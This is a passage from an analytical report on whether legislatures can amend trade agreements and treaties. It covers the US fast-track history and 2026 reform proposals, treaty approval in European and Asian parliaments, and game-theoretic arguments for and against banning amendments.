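| 1984 | 386–1 | 96–0 | Extended to bilateral free trade agreements |
| 1988 | 376–45 | 85–11 | Renewed |
| 1993 | 295–126 | 76–16 | Extended for the Uruguay Round only |
| 1998 | 180–243 | No vote | Failed |
| 2002 | 215–212 | 64–34 | Renewed |
| 2015 | 218–208 | 60–38 | Renewed |

Fast track has lapsed three times: from 1994 to 2002, from 2007 to 2015, and since July 2021. During the first lapse, Clinton and the Republican leaders of Congress both wanted to renew it but could not agree on objectives for labor and the environment. House leaders withdrew a bill in 1997 because it lacked the votes, and the House defeated another in 1998. Congress renewed fast track in 2002 under the name "trade promotion authority," partly because "fast track" had a bad reputation.

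The 2015 renewal took two attempts in the House. In May the Senate passed a bill that combined fast track with aid for workers who lose their jobs to foreign competition. On June 12 the House voted on the two parts separately, and both had to pass. Fast track passed by 219 to 211, but the aid failed by 126 to 302, so the whole bill failed. Six days later, the House added the fast-track provisions, without the aid, to an unrelated bill and passed it. The Senate passed that bill on June 24.

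The expiry dates also influenced negotiations. The United States and Canada signed their free trade agreement on January 2, 1988, the day the authority ran out. Governments signed the Uruguay Round agreements on April 15, 1994, a day before the deadline. The United States signed agreements with Panama on June 28, 2007, and South Korea on June 30, just before the 2002 law expired on July 1. If a foreign government missed the date, its concessions would have depended on an ordinary bill, which Congress could amend. The deadlines probably helped close these deals, and the rush may explain why some of them needed more work afterwards.

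### Trade deals without a vote

Since the third lapse began, presidents have mostly made trade deals without sending them to Congress, a practice that predates the lapse. In 2011 the Obama administration signed a multilateral agreement against counterfeiting and argued that the agreement did not need congressional approval because existing copyright and trademark law already met its terms. Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, objected that the administration was confusing joining an agreement with carrying it out. He argued that Congress should decide whether to join even if no statute has to change, because after a promise to keep the law as it is, later legislation could breach the agreement.

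The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional and Executive Authority Over Foreign Trade Agreements* (2025) uses the term "hybrid" for agreements that Congress has not specifically approved but that presidents say rest at least partly on existing statutes. President Joe Biden's administration concluded several such agreements with a group of Indo-Pacific countries, on supply chains, clean energy, and tax and corruption. The trade part of those talks produced no agreement.

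A trade agreement that Congress never votes on can still have large domestic consequences. In March 2023 the administration signed an agreement with Japan on critical minerals for electric vehicle batteries. It cut no tariffs and mostly confirmed existing obligations. But a new tax credit for electric vehicles depended partly on whether the battery minerals came from the United States or a country with which it had a "free trade agreement," a term Congress had not defined. The Treasury Department decided that the Japanese deal counted. Members of Congress protested and introduced a bill to limit the term to agreements that Congress had approved. The dispute lost most of its importance in 2025, when Congress ended the credit for vehicles acquired after September 30 of that year.

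Congress responded more effectively to an agreement with Taiwan, signed on June 1, 2023, which covered customs procedures, regulation and corruption. The administration did not submit it for approval, so Congress passed a law approving it anyway. The law declared that the president "lacks the authority to enter into binding trade agreements absent approval from Congress." It also barred the Treasury from treating the agreement as a free trade agreement for the vehicle credit, and set rules for any further agreement in the same talks with Taiwan:

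- Congress must approve the agreement by law, and the administration must publish the text at least 60 days before signing.
- Congressional committees must have time to review American negotiating texts before Taiwan sees them, and certain members can ask for up to 15 more days.

Biden signed the law that August but wrote that he would disregard its rules on sharing negotiating texts and adding members of Congress to the delegation where they infringed his constitutional power to negotiate. He did not object to the requirement for congressional approval. Members had no say over the terms of the first agreement, which they were never supposed to vote on, but they used it to gain leverage over the next one.

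The 2025 deals with Britain and the European Union left Congress even less to vote on. President Donald Trump had raised tariffs on most imports, claiming powers that Congress had delegated, and then offered to lower some of them for countries that made concessions. Under the British deal, announced in May, the United States promised to admit 100,000 British cars a year at a 10 percent tariff. The European deal, announced in July, generally capped tariffs on European goods at 15 percent. The British text states that it is not legally binding, and the European Union described its deal the same way. The Congressional Research Service concludes that the president may have the power to make such non-binding deals even if he could not make binding ones on the same terms. Opponents could reply that the commitments are so specific that calling them non-binding is merely a way to avoid Congress,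 which has traditionally approved such agreements.

Congress has given partners in these deals no assurance, and the president's own powers can change. Mayer Brown's *Congressional Affairs Quarterly Update* (2026) reports that in early 2026 the Supreme Court removed the emergency authority behind many of the 2025 tariffs, leaving the administration to replace them under other statutes. Mondaq's *USTR Releases The President's 2026 Trade Policy Agenda* (2026) describes how the administration told Congress in March that it planned to turn its frameworks with the European Union, Japan, India, South Korea and others into concrete agreements. Whether the president could conclude a binding version of the British or European deal without Congress is legally disputed. LeClercq argues that the lapse of fast track has led to hurried deals with unrealistic commitments, citing one the United States negotiated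 with Cambodia within months.

### Senator Wyden's bill

On July 22, 2026, Wyden introduced the *Congressional Trade Powers Reform Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), under which no trade agreement that binds the United States would have any force until an act of Congress approved it. The definition covers any agreement on trade in goods or services that would require the United States "to change or maintain current law." Because of the word "maintain," an agreement that only promises to keep existing law would need a vote too, which counters the argument the Obama administration made in 2011. It is less clear whether the bill would cover a deal like the European one, which the parties call non-binding.

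The bill would also require Congress to approve most new tariffs that a president proposes, and for these tariffs it includes an expedited procedure. A new joint committee of ten members would review each proposal, and if it recommended the tariff, Congress would have 30 days to enact a one-sentence resolution approving it. In each chamber, the trade committee would lose control of the resolution after ten days. An approved tariff would last at most 180 days unless Congress extended it.

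But the bill contains no such procedure for trade agreements, which would need ordinary bills. If Congress passed Wyden's bill without also renewing fast track, it would regain its vote on trade agreements but, as before 1974, foreign governments would have no assurance that Congress would not amend the agreements they had negotiated.

Senator Wyden's office presented his trade bill as a way to end decades of executive overreach in the Senate Finance Committee's *Wyden Introduces Bill to Reassert Congressional Authority Over International Trade* (2026), and listed endorsements from small-business groups, the Progressive Policy Institute and the National Taxpayers Union. The bill went to the Finance Committee and will die when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes first. Wyden will be better placed to try again because Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and he is due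 to become the committee's chairman, according to The Daily Beast's *Dems Pick First Target in Plot to Tear Trump's Agenda Apart*. He aims first to repeal Trump's tariffs on Canadian goods.

A repeal or a new approval requirement would still face Trump's veto. *Democrats gain influence over trade agenda but impact may be limited* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) reports that Reuters projected Democrats would hold at least 54 Senate seats, well short of the 67 needed to override a veto. Trade experts quoted in the article expected hearings and investigations, and one said Democrats had yet to agree on a more proactive trade agenda.

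Proposals for new negotiating authority have been narrower than the old fast-track laws. In February 2025, Senators Chris Coons and Jerry Moran introduced a bill to authorize a comprehensive agreement with Britain (U.S. Senate, 2025). That December, Coons and Senator Todd Young introduced a Digital Trade Promotion Act, which Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg lists among pending trade bills. Neither bill would restore general negotiating authority.

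The administration may not want Congress to vote on changes to the USMCA. On the eve of the agreement's review in July 2026, Representative Adrian Smith, the Republican who chairs the House trade subcommittee, said that "there's a path" by which Congress would not have to vote on them, according to Semafor's *Republicans back Trump's USMCA punt* (2026). By late November, Trump was hinting that separate deals with Canada and Mexico were close, according to Legal 500's *Post-Election Trade Outlook* (2026). Any legislation those deals require would go to committees that Democrats will chair from January.

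## Can legislators outside the United States amend a treaty?

Almost no legislature outside the United States can change the agreed text of a treaty. Germany, France and the European Union permanently bar their legislatures from amending any treaty that needs their approval, whatever its subject. Congress gave up amendments by statute, only for trade agreements and for a few years at a time. Legislatures differ more in whether they can block a treaty. The European Parliament can stop the EU from joining an agreement, while the British government can ratify a treaty over the objection of the House of Lords.

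### Texts that legislators cannot change

The Bundestag, the directly elected chamber of Germany's parliament, must approve treaties that regulate the country's political relations or concern matters of federal legislation. Members may not propose amendments to these treaties and must vote on each one as a whole. The new rules of procedure that the governing parties proposed in September 2025, *Neufassung der Geschäftsordnung des Deutschen Bundestages* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2025), keep both provisions. Treaties normally get two readings, while bills get three.

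In France, legislators cannot amend a treaty because the constitution leaves negotiating and ratifying treaties to the executive, according to *La ratification des traités*, a guide from the Assemblée nationale, the lower house. Parliament's role is to pass a law authorizing ratification. Until 2003, the Assembly's rules explicitly barred amendments to these bills. The Assembly then dropped that rule, but members gained little beyond the ability to add another agreement to a bill, or to remove one if the bill covers several.

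French legislators have occasionally had a treaty's text corrected. Between 2012 and 2017, the National Assembly's foreign affairs committee considered an agreement with the United States on compensation for Holocaust victims deported from France. The committee approved it only after the two governments corrected the wording of the first article through an exchange of diplomatic notes, using the Vienna Convention's procedure for fixing errors. Legislators cannot use that procedure to change terms they object to.

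The European Parliament votes on many of the agreements that the EU joins. Under Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the Council, which represents the member governments, concludes agreements for the EU. It needs Parliament's consent for several categories, including agreements on subjects where the two institutions normally legislate together. Trade agreements and the Council of Europe's convention on artificial intelligence both fall into that category. Parliament gives or refuses consent in a single vote, and members may not propose amendments.

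In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which has about 170 members, decides whether to ratify treaties and important agreements. The government submits the signed text, and neither the constitution nor the 1990 law on treaty procedure gives the committee the power to rewrite it. That law requires the committee to decide on any treaty that conflicts with existing Chinese statutes. The committee rarely, if ever, rejects what the government submits, because the Communist Party leadership settles the country's position beforehand. An agreement is more likely to stall before the committee votes, as with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which China signed in 1998 and has never ratified.

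Japan's cabinet concludes treaties but needs the approval of the Diet, the national parliament. The constitution does not mention amendments to treaties, and Japanese governments have held that the Diet may approve or refuse a treaty but not alter it. British legislators don't vote to approve treaties, but they have a limited time to object.

| Legislature | Its part in a treaty | Can it attach conditions? | Can it amend the implementing law? |
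|---|---|---|---|
| European Parliament | One vote to give or refuse consent | No, but it can make recommendations during the talks | Yes, together with the Council |
| German Bundestag | Approves the treaty by law, as a whole | Not to the treaty, but it can pass resolutions | Yes, if the changes are in a separate bill |
| French parliament | Authorizes ratification by law | No | Yes |
| Japanese Diet | Approves the treaty; the lower house can prevail | Only non-binding resolutions | Yes |
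| UK Parliament | Can object within 21 sitting days | No | Yes |
| China's Standing Committee | Decides on ratification | Yes, including reservations | Yes |

Outside the American fast-track system, legislators usually vote separately on a treaty and on the law that carries it out. They can therefore weaken the law after the government has ratified the treaty. Some governments avoid this by changing the law first. France, for example, waited until its domestic law complied with the OECD convention against bribery before letting the convention take effect in France.

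Approval can be slow even when amendments are banned. According to the Assemblée nationale, the average French agreement takes three years and two months from signature to ratification. About 23 of those months pass before the cabinet considers the bill, 12 are spent in parliament, and three are spent completing the formalities. Most agreements don't get a debate in the full chamber. In the 2012–17 term, the Assembly approved 156 agreements under a simplified procedure in which no member speaks, and debated 23. In the next term, when party group leaders demanded debates more often, it approved 58 under the simplified procedure and debated 51. The process can take weeks when the government is in a hurry. Parliament authorized a 2020 decision on the EU's revenues within eight weeks of the deal in Brussels.

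The European Parliament has a looser timetable than Congress does under fast track. If the responsible committee hasn't made a recommendation after six months, the leaders of the political groups may put the agreement on the agenda or extend the deadline, according to the European Parliament's summary of its rules. Parliament may also suspend the procedure for up to a year.

### Conditions, resolutions and later changes

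Unlike American senators, French legislators cannot attach reservations, conditions or interpretive declarations when they vote to authorize ratification of a treaty. The Constitutional Council, which reviews the National Assembly's rules, decided this in 2003. The government decides on reservations and tells the foreign affairs committee what it plans, so members can debate them but not vote on them. The Assembly's guide defends this practice by arguing that the government can later change or withdraw a reservation without going back to parliament.

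The rules of Germany's Bundestag let it pass a resolution alongside a treaty. The resolution can contain opinions, recommendations or requests to the government, and members vote on it after the treaty. In 1963 the Bundestag went further with the Élysée Treaty, a treaty of friendship with France. It left the treaty unchanged but added a preamble to the law approving it. The preamble reaffirmed Germany's ties with the United States and NATO and supported Britain's entry into the European Communities. Charles de Gaulle, the French president, had hoped the treaty would loosen Germany's ties to Washington. The preamble changed none of the treaty's obligations, but it took away much of what he wanted from it.

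China's Standing Committee has more formal freedom in approving treaties than the French or German legislatures. In 2001 it ratified the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights with a statement that China would apply the clause on trade unions consistently with its own laws. The government itself proposes such statements, so they show how China limits its commitments but are little evidence of legislators' influence.

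The European Parliament tries to influence agreements before they are final. According to Parltrack, a website that compiles Parliament's records, members voted 650 to 15 for a rule that lets Parliament adopt recommendations at any stage of the negotiations and require negotiators to take them into account before the EU concludes the agreement. A committee considering a request for consent can also present an interim report with recommendations. Neither tool can force a partner government to accept a change. Negotiators' main reason to listen is that Parliament can reject the finished text.

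Governments can also develop an agreement after legislators have approved it. In 1999, NATO adopted a new strategic concept without a vote in the Bundestag. Germany's constitutional court held that a government violates the Bundestag's rights if it develops such a treaty system beyond what the Bundestag authorized (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2001). But it also found that the new concept was not a treaty, so the legislators who brought the case lost. The ruling leaves governments considerable room to reinterpret an agreement within its original purpose. Legislators who cannot amend a text therefore have a reason to check carefully how the parties can change it later.

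### Refusals that changed the outcome

SWIFT, a Belgian company, carries payment messages between banks. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, the US Treasury used data from the company's American servers to trace terrorist financing. When SWIFT decided to keep its European messages on servers in Europe, the United States needed the EU's agreement to keep using them. EU governments signed a nine-month interim deal on November 30, 2009, one day before the Lisbon Treaty gave the European Parliament the power to refuse such agreements.

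The deal took effect provisionally on February 1, 2010. Ten days later Parliament rejected it by 378 votes to 196, with 31 abstentions, and the deal lapsed. Many members objected to the bulk transfer of Europeans' data and the lack of legal remedies, and resented the timing of the signature.

The two sides then negotiated a second agreement, which Parliament approved on July 8 by 484 votes to 109, with 12 abstentions. The new agreement required Europol, the EU's police agency, to check each American request for data, let an EU appointee monitor the searches and gave Europeans new rights of redress. The bulk transfers continued, and in 2011 the body supervising Europol's handling of personal data found that the American requests were too vague for Europol to check properly. Parliament had still got a different text within five months by refusing the first one, but it had only one foreign partner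 to persuade, and that partner badly wanted the data.

The next major agreement that Parliament refused was the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA), which set standards for enforcing copyright and trademarks. Senator Wyden had wanted Congress to decide on it. The EU and 22 of its member states signed ACTA in January 2012. Protesters in many European cities feared that it would push internet companies to police their users. The European Commission, which had negotiated for the EU, asked the Court of Justice whether the agreement respected fundamental rights and urged Parliament to wait for the answer. Parliament instead rejected ACTA on July 4, 2012, by 478 votes to 39, with 165 abstentions.

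The parties didn't reopen the text. ACTA needed six ratifications to take effect, and only Japan ratified it. Members who liked most of the agreement but disliked its internet provisions couldn't vote for one without the other, which probably explains some of the abstentions. Rejecting a treaty can work as a demand for changes if the other parties are willing to renegotiate. Here, eight other countries, including the United States and Japan, had already signed, and governments were unlikely to agree on terms that would satisfy the protesters.

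### Agreements already in operation

Governments can agree to apply a treaty provisionally before every party has ratified it. For the EU, the Council makes that decision. This avoids waiting years for national parliaments to ratify, but companies and officials may have adjusted to the agreement by the time those parliaments vote.

Applying a treaty before every legislature has approved it can weaken the effect of a later refusal. The European Parliament approved CETA, the trade agreement between the EU and Canada, in February 2017, and most of it has applied since September 21 of that year. Some provisions, including a tribunal for disputes between investors and governments, must wait until every member state has ratified the agreement. National parliaments have a vote because the agreement covers some subjects on which the EU shares power with its members.

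France's National Assembly authorized ratification in July 2019 by 266 votes to 213. The government then withheld the bill from the Senate for more than four years, until the Communist group used its reserved debating time to bring it up. On March 21, 2024, senators voted 211 to 44 against authorizing ratification, but the agreement continued to apply.

The bill could still go back to the Assembly after the Senate rejected it, but the government did not send it there. EU governments had agreed in 2016 that provisional application would end if a country formally notified the EU that its ratification had failed permanently. France gave no such notice, and neither did Cyprus, whose parliament had voted against the agreement in 2020.

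The SWIFT deal had also been operating provisionally when the European Parliament rejected it, but only for ten days, and the EU could not conclude it without Parliament's consent. A national parliament's refusal stops CETA only if that country's government acts on it. The French government has a similar choice after a favorable vote, since the law lets it postpone ratification. Supporters of provisional application can fairly reply that one chamber in one country should not hold up an agreement that a directly elected European Parliament has approved. But French law gave the senators a vote on the agreement, and the government could disregard the result.

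Legislators can sometimes exert more pressure by delaying a bill than by rejecting it. The French Assembly could vote to adjourn a treaty bill until it abolished that motion in 2019. In 2003 its foreign affairs committee used the motion on a bill covering six conventions on seafarers, and the government put off the debate for several months. The committee can still advise the government that a vote would be untimely. Bills for an extradition agreement with Hong Kong and for judicial cooperation with Mali never reached the full chamber because political conditions in both places had changed.

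### Approval without a vote

British law goes furthest in allowing ratification without a vote. Under the *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010*, a minister must lay a treaty before Parliament and publish it. The government may then ratify the treaty if 21 sitting days pass without either House resolving against it. The Act wrote into law a convention that dated from 1924.

If only the House of Lords objects to a treaty, the government can still ratify it after explaining why, according to the UK Parliament's *Scrutiny of international agreements*. If the House of Commons objects, the minister's explanation starts another 21-day period, in which the Commons may object again. Under the *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010*, this can happen any number of times, so a majority could block a treaty indefinitely. But it would have to find time for a debate, and the government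 controls most of the Commons timetable.

Lord Goldsmith, a former attorney general who then chaired the Lords committee that examines treaties, wrote in *Treaty scrutiny* (2025) that the Commons has never used this power. The Lords have objected once, in January 2024, to an agreement on sending asylum seekers to Rwanda. They resolved that the government should not ratify it until its promised protections were in place, in effect asking for a condition. The government ratified it three months later.

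Ministers can also avoid the procedure. According to the UK Parliament's *Ministerial statement under Section 22 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act*, they may bypass it in "exceptional" cases, a term the Act leaves undefined, unless either House has already objected. More often, they choose a form of agreement that doesn't need ratification. The first Rwanda arrangement was a non-binding memorandum, and the government turned to a treaty only later. Britain's 2025 tariff deal with the United States was also outside the procedure, and neither Parliament nor Congress formally voted on it.

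Successive governments have defended the system as a "flexible and proportionate framework." They argue that ministers need freedom to strike deals, and that treaties have no effect in domestic law until Parliament legislates. The second argument is good where a treaty needs a new statute, since members can then amend or reject the bill. But Goldsmith points out that many treaties need no legislation, or need it only for a few provisions, and that the main policy choices are fixed by the time a bill arrives. Most other countries where treaties need legislation to take effect in domestic law still require their parliaments to approve at least some treaties.

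The House of Lords International Agreements Committee reports that it asked for changes in September 2025 and that the government replied in December. The government accepted many of the practical recommendations but refused to change the law. Free trade agreements already get three to four months of scrutiny under an informal arrangement, but the committee had just over three weeks for the agreement transferring the Chagos Islands to Mauritius, which caused intense public controversy. The committee proposed that ministers normally grant one extension of up to 21 days when it gave good reasons, but the government's response did not directly address this proposal.

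Peers debated the report on March 16, 2026. According to *Treaty Scrutiny in Westminster (International Agreements Committee Report)* (2026) in Hansard, the official record, Goldsmith said the government tends to refuse the Commons time to debate treaties. Several peers had previously argued that British negotiators would benefit from being able to tell a partner that a term "will not wash in Westminster." That is plausible, but it depends on partners believing that Parliament might refuse. Lord Johnson of Lainston, a former Conservative minister who succeeded Goldsmith as the committee's chair, said he didn't expect the government to change the statutory process soon.

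In Japan, the lower house must vote on a treaty, but the treaty can pass without the upper house's approval. Article 61 of the constitution applies the rule for the budget to treaties, as the NUS Centre for International Law's *Compilation of Provisions on Treaty Practice* (2012) shows. The lower house's decision becomes the Diet's if the two houses disagree and a joint committee cannot settle the matter, or if the upper house takes no final action within 30 days of receiving the treaty, not counting recesses.

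Japan's government relied on that deadline in 1960 for a revised security treaty with the United States. The new text committed the United States to defend Japan and ended the American right to help suppress internal disturbances there. It also kept American bases in the country, which opponents feared would draw Japan into a war. Members of the lower house had questioned ministers about the treaty in committee for months. On the night of May 19, Socialist members blocked the speaker's way to the chair to stop a vote, and police carried them out. The governing party extended the session and approved the treaty shortly after midnight, with the opposition absent.

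Prime Minister Nobusuke Kishi then only had to wait for the treaty to be approved automatically. Hundreds of thousands of people protested around the Diet, a student died in a clash with police on June 15, and the government called off a visit by President Dwight Eisenhower. The treaty was approved at the start of June 19 without a vote in the upper house. The US Senate consented to it three days later by a vote of 90 to 2. On June 23 the governments exchanged ratifications, and Kishi announced his resignation.

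The 30-day rule has the reasonable purpose of preventing an upper house from holding up a treaty that the chamber to which the cabinet answers has approved. The lower house had also examined the text at length, and refusing it would have left the less favorable 1951 treaty in place. But once the lower house had voted, the government no longer needed to answer questions or win over anyone in the upper house. The deadline gave the United States certainty, but it also removed the protests' last chance to affect the outcome in the Diet.

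Japan's 30-day rule for approving treaties does not cover the laws needed to carry them out. If the upper house rejects an ordinary bill, the lower house can override it only with a two-thirds vote of the members present. A government without that majority could therefore get an agreement approved and still fail to pass the laws needed to comply with it.

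## What does a ban on amendments gain, and what does it cost?

The fullest arguments about banning amendments come from the United States because Congress, unlike the French and German parliaments, has to decide every few years whether to give them up. Supporters of fast track argue that other governments make their best offers only if Congress cannot reopen the deal. They also say that members who cannot amend an agreement escape pressure to insert favors for local industries. Critics object that members must accept or reject a package that other people wrote, partly in secret.

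### What other governments fear

Negotiators tend to save their most painful concessions for the end, when they will close the deal. If Congress could amend an agreement after signature, a partner would expect a second round of demands and would do better to hold something back for it. Partners were reluctant to negotiate on those terms, which was one reason the Senate Finance Committee backed an up-or-down vote in 1974.

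The best-known description of this problem is political scientist Robert Putnam's *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988), which compares international negotiation to a "two-level game" that a head of government plays at two tables at once. Foreign counterparts sit at one table, and legislators, interest groups and advisers sit at the other. The leader needs the domestic side to accept any deal. Robert Strauss, who led the American side in the Tokyo Round, said he spent as much time negotiating with Congress and domestic groups as with foreign governments.

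Putnam treats domestic approval as a yes-or-no decision because an amended text needs every other party's consent. On this view, a ban on amendments takes away only the legislature's power to make counteroffers.

Governments sometimes break promises because they gain by it. Putnam distinguishes this from "involuntary defection," in which a leader means to keep a promise but cannot get it approved at home. His classic case is Congress's refusal to abolish the American Selling Price after the Kennedy Round. Fear of such a failure can do as much damage as the failure itself. Between 1985 and 1987, German doubts that President Reagan could deliver any promised cut in the budget deficit were a key obstacle to economic coordination among Western governments. A government that doubts its partner can win approval will also ask for more compensation, and it may exaggerate its doubts to get better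 terms.

Other governments may trust a president's promise without a ban on amendments if the president can keep it without new legislation. At a summit in Bonn in 1978, President Carter promised to end controls on American oil prices as part of a wider economic bargain. The negotiators spent much of their time on whether he could deliver, and Carter told reporters afterwards that "each of us has been careful not to promise more than he can deliver." He had the power to end the controls himself, and the others trusted his promise. Germany and Japan enacted their parts of the bargain more than six months before Carter acted on his. A guaranteed vote on the agreed text is worth more when a president's promise depends on new legislation, because the president cannot offer the same assurance.

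### A worked example

Whether legislators gain from giving up amendments depends on how far the other side would have moved. Suppose two governments are negotiating a limit on a technology, with strictness measured from 0 to 100. Without an agreement there is no limit, so the status quo is 0. The negotiators settle on 50. The pivotal legislator, whose vote decides the majority, would ideally set the limit at 30. Each legislator prefers the option closer to their own ideal.

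Under a ban on amendments, the pivotal legislator chooses between the agreement's limit of 50 and the status quo of 0, which means no limit. Her ideal is 30, which is 20 points from the agreement and 30 from the status quo, so she votes yes. She would approve any limit up to 60, twice her ideal, because anything higher is further from her ideal than no limit at all. Putnam calls the set of agreements that would pass such a vote a "win-set." Hers runs from 0 to 60, and two governments can agree only where their win-sets overlap.

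If she can amend the text, she has a majority for changing 50 to 30. The table shows what happens next, depending on the loosest limit the partner will accept.

| Legislator's ideal | Partner's minimum | Legislature may amend | Amendments banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 40 | Amends to 30; partner refuses; result 0 | Approves 50 |
| 30 | 25 | Amends to 30; partner accepts; result 30 | Approves 50 |
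| 20 | 25 or 40 | Amends to 20; partner refuses; result 0 | Rejects 50; result 0 |

If the partner insists on a limit of at least 40, an amendment lowering the limit from 50 to 30 kills the agreement and leaves no limit. The legislator who wanted 30 would still have preferred 50 to no limit, so the ban serves her interests as well as the executive's.

If the partner had been willing to go down to 25, the amendment would have survived. The ban would then leave her 20 points worse off and protect nothing. It would only move power from the legislature to the executive, which chose 50.

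If the legislator's ideal is 20, she votes the text down even under the ban, because 50 is 30 points from her ideal and the status quo is only 20 points away. If the partner's minimum had been 25, the negotiators could have avoided this by agreeing on a text between 25 and 40, since she would have approved anything below 40. Even with a ban on amendments, negotiators still have to find out what legislators will accept.

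The example favors the ban by assuming that the legislator does not know the partner's minimum. If she knew it was 40, she would amend the text to 40 instead of 30, the partner would accept, and she would do better than under the ban. Amendments therefore do harm mainly when legislators misjudge how far the other side will go, or when the parties cannot easily reopen the talks.

Both conditions are common. Putnam found that the negotiators at Bonn usually misread politics in one another's countries, and legislators, who have less contact with foreign governments, are unlikely to do better. Negotiators also have an incentive to exaggerate the limits on what they can concede. In an agreement with thirty parties, a legislature would have to guess the least that the most demanding government would accept and then obtain consent from all of them.

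A single scale also leaves out cases in which legislators disagree about the kind of agreement they want. Putnam gives an example with two possible deals, A and B:

- 45 percent of voters like A best and would rather have no deal than B.
- 45 percent like B best and would rather have no deal than A.
- 10 percent like B best but would accept A.

In a yes-or-no vote, either deal passes with 55 percent. If voters could amend A, the 55 percent who prefer B would turn it into B. If the partner would accept only A, the amendment would destroy an agreement that a majority was ready to approve. Here, internal division gives the negotiator two deals to choose from, provided that nobody can amend them, although such division is often thought to make a country a difficult partner.

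### Protection from one another

The other argument for the ban is that without it, members of Congress might change agreements to satisfy lobbyists. In 1930, when Congress still set tariffs itself, producers pressed it for protection at the start of the Depression. Congress passed the Smoot-Hawley Tariff Act, which set very high rates, and other countries retaliated. Congress has passed no general tariff law since. In 1974, some members feared similar lobbying.

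The economists Celik, Karabay and McLaren (2015), in *When Is It Optimal to Delegate*, use a parable to explain why legislators would vote to limit their own power by banning amendments. Castaways who distrust one another land on an island with some supplies and find a loaded pistol. Whoever wakes first could seize it and take everything, so nobody can sleep, and they vote to throw it into a volcano. The castaways represent members of Congress, and the pistol represents the power to amend a trade agreement.

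In the formal version, each district depends on one of three industries, and the president wants whatever is best for the whole country. If Congress keeps its power over the terms, a member chosen at random proposes a full set of tariffs. Each member wants protection for the local industry and cheap imports of everything else. To win a majority, the proposer must share the benefits with one other industry, at the third's expense. If the proposal fails, another randomly chosen member makes one. Congress can override a presidential veto with a two-thirds vote, and members from two industries can supply those votes if all three industries are equally widespread.

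Nobody knows in advance who will propose or who will be left out. When industries are alike in size, geographical spread and existing tariffs, every district can expect to do worse from this contest than from free trade, which the president would choose. All members therefore vote to give up the power.

The result depends on that symmetry. If one industry dominates most districts, its representatives expect to win the contest over amendments, so they never grant fast track. Large differences in the size of industries have a similar effect. Very unequal existing tariffs can prevent free trade even under fast track, because representatives of the most protected industries would vote against losing that protection.

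Celik and colleagues assume a country too small to affect world prices, which excludes bargaining with foreign governments as a motive for banning amendments. They regard that motive as complementary to the one they study. Their reasoning also applies beyond trade. In 1990 Congress created a commission to choose which military bases to close, and Congress votes on the commission's whole list without amendments. Otherwise, each member would fight to save the local base.

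This argument is strongest for agreements that contain many separate benefits. A tariff schedule has thousands of lines, and any of them may matter to some district. An agreement built around one shared limit gives members fewer favors to trade, although they can still ask for exemptions. The better reason to ban amendments to such an agreement is the assurance this gives other governments.

The ban also leaves the executive free to grant favors of its own. Putnam notes that the Carter White House offered public works projects and other inducements to senators wavering over the Panama Canal treaties. The concessions to sugar and textile interests that saved CAFTA-DR from defeat worked the same way. A president needs only enough votes to pass the agreement, so a small concession to an undecided member can help more than a large one to a committed supporter. Under the ban, fewer members can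 demand favors, but those whose votes are in doubt have more bargaining power.

### Evidence from divided government

An up-or-down vote can make an agreement more protectionist than it would be if the president had a free hand. Lohmann and O'Halloran (1994), in *Divided government and U.S. trade policy*, start from a Congress whose members trade support for one another's tariffs. This leaves the country with too much protection, and Congress can avoid this by delegating tariff policy to the president.

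A majority in Congress will be less willing to trust a president from the other party. In the model, it still delegates but requires the president to bring back proposals for an up-or-down vote. To win that vote, the president has to accept more protection than he would otherwise choose. Lohmann and O'Halloran studied American trade policy between 1949 and 1990 and found that when different parties controlled Congress and the White House, Congress placed tighter limits on presidents' trade powers and trade policy was significantly more protectionist.

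The comparison suggests that an up-or-down vote gives Congress a good deal of influence over what a president negotiates. Members can affect an agreement without amending it if the president knows what they will reject. But they would have even more influence if they could amend it. In the model, if Congress could freely amend proposals, the president would have no discretion, and the result would be whatever Congress would have done alone.

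The historical evidence is less conclusive than the theory. Lohmann and O'Halloran compare periods of divided and unified government, which does not isolate the effect of a ban on amendments. For much of the period, presidents could also cut tariffs by proclamation. Hiscox (1999), writing mainly about the 1934 trade act in *The Magic Bullet*, argues that explanations based on delegation fit poorly with a century of congressional votes and overlook changes in the interests each party represented. Democrats in Congress were the more liberal party on trade until around 1970, and Republicans have been since. That reversal came in the middle of the years Lohmann and O'Halloran studied, so some of what looks like an effect of divided government may reflect which party held which branch.

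### Can a legislature get better terms by refusing the ban?

A negotiator with little freedom at home can sometimes get better terms. The economist Thomas Schelling made this point in 1960, and Putnam built it into his account of two-level games. During the talks on the Panama Canal, the American secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that any treaty would have to satisfy at least 67 senators.

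The worked example shows both the advantage and the danger. A pivotal legislator whose ideal is 30 will approve anything up to 60, and the partner will accept 40 or more, so the agreement can fall anywhere between 40 and 60. If approval required two-thirds of the votes, the pivotal legislator's ideal might be 22. She would approve nothing above 44, so the agreement would have to fall between 40 and 44, close to the partner's minimum. If approval required a still larger majority and the pivotal legislator's ideal dropped to 18, the limit would be 36 and no agreement would be possible.

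*Fast Track Authority and International Trade Negotiations* (Conconi, Facchini and Zanardi, 2007) applies this reasoning to amendments. In its model, two large countries begin in a tariff war and can both gain by cutting tariffs. The foreign executive negotiates alone. The home country represents the United States, and its Congress decides beforehand whether to grant fast track.

If Congress grants fast track, the president negotiates for the country as a whole. If Congress refuses, both executives know that it will rewrite any agreement it dislikes, so the foreign government is in effect bargaining with the majority in Congress. A majority from districts that compete with imports wants a deal less than the president does, so the foreign country has to concede more. According to the model, refusing fast track therefore usually gets the United States better terms. The exception is a Congress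 with a majority from export districts, which would want a deal even more than the president does.

In the model, some members from districts that rely on exports should vote against fast track even though they want an agreement, because their protectionist colleagues would extract more concessions from the foreign government than the president would. This works only if those colleagues are not so protectionist that they ruin the deal.

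To test the model, Conconi and colleagues examined 3,068 votes that members of both chambers cast on fast track between 1974 and 2002. For each state or district, they calculated the ratio of workers in exporting industries to workers in import-competing industries, relative to the national ratio. Members from more export-oriented places were more likely to support fast track. An increase of one standard deviation in this measure raised the probability of a yes vote by about four percentage points, controlling for party, chamber, state and year. Party mattered much more, with Democrats about 29 percentage points less likely than other members to vote yes.

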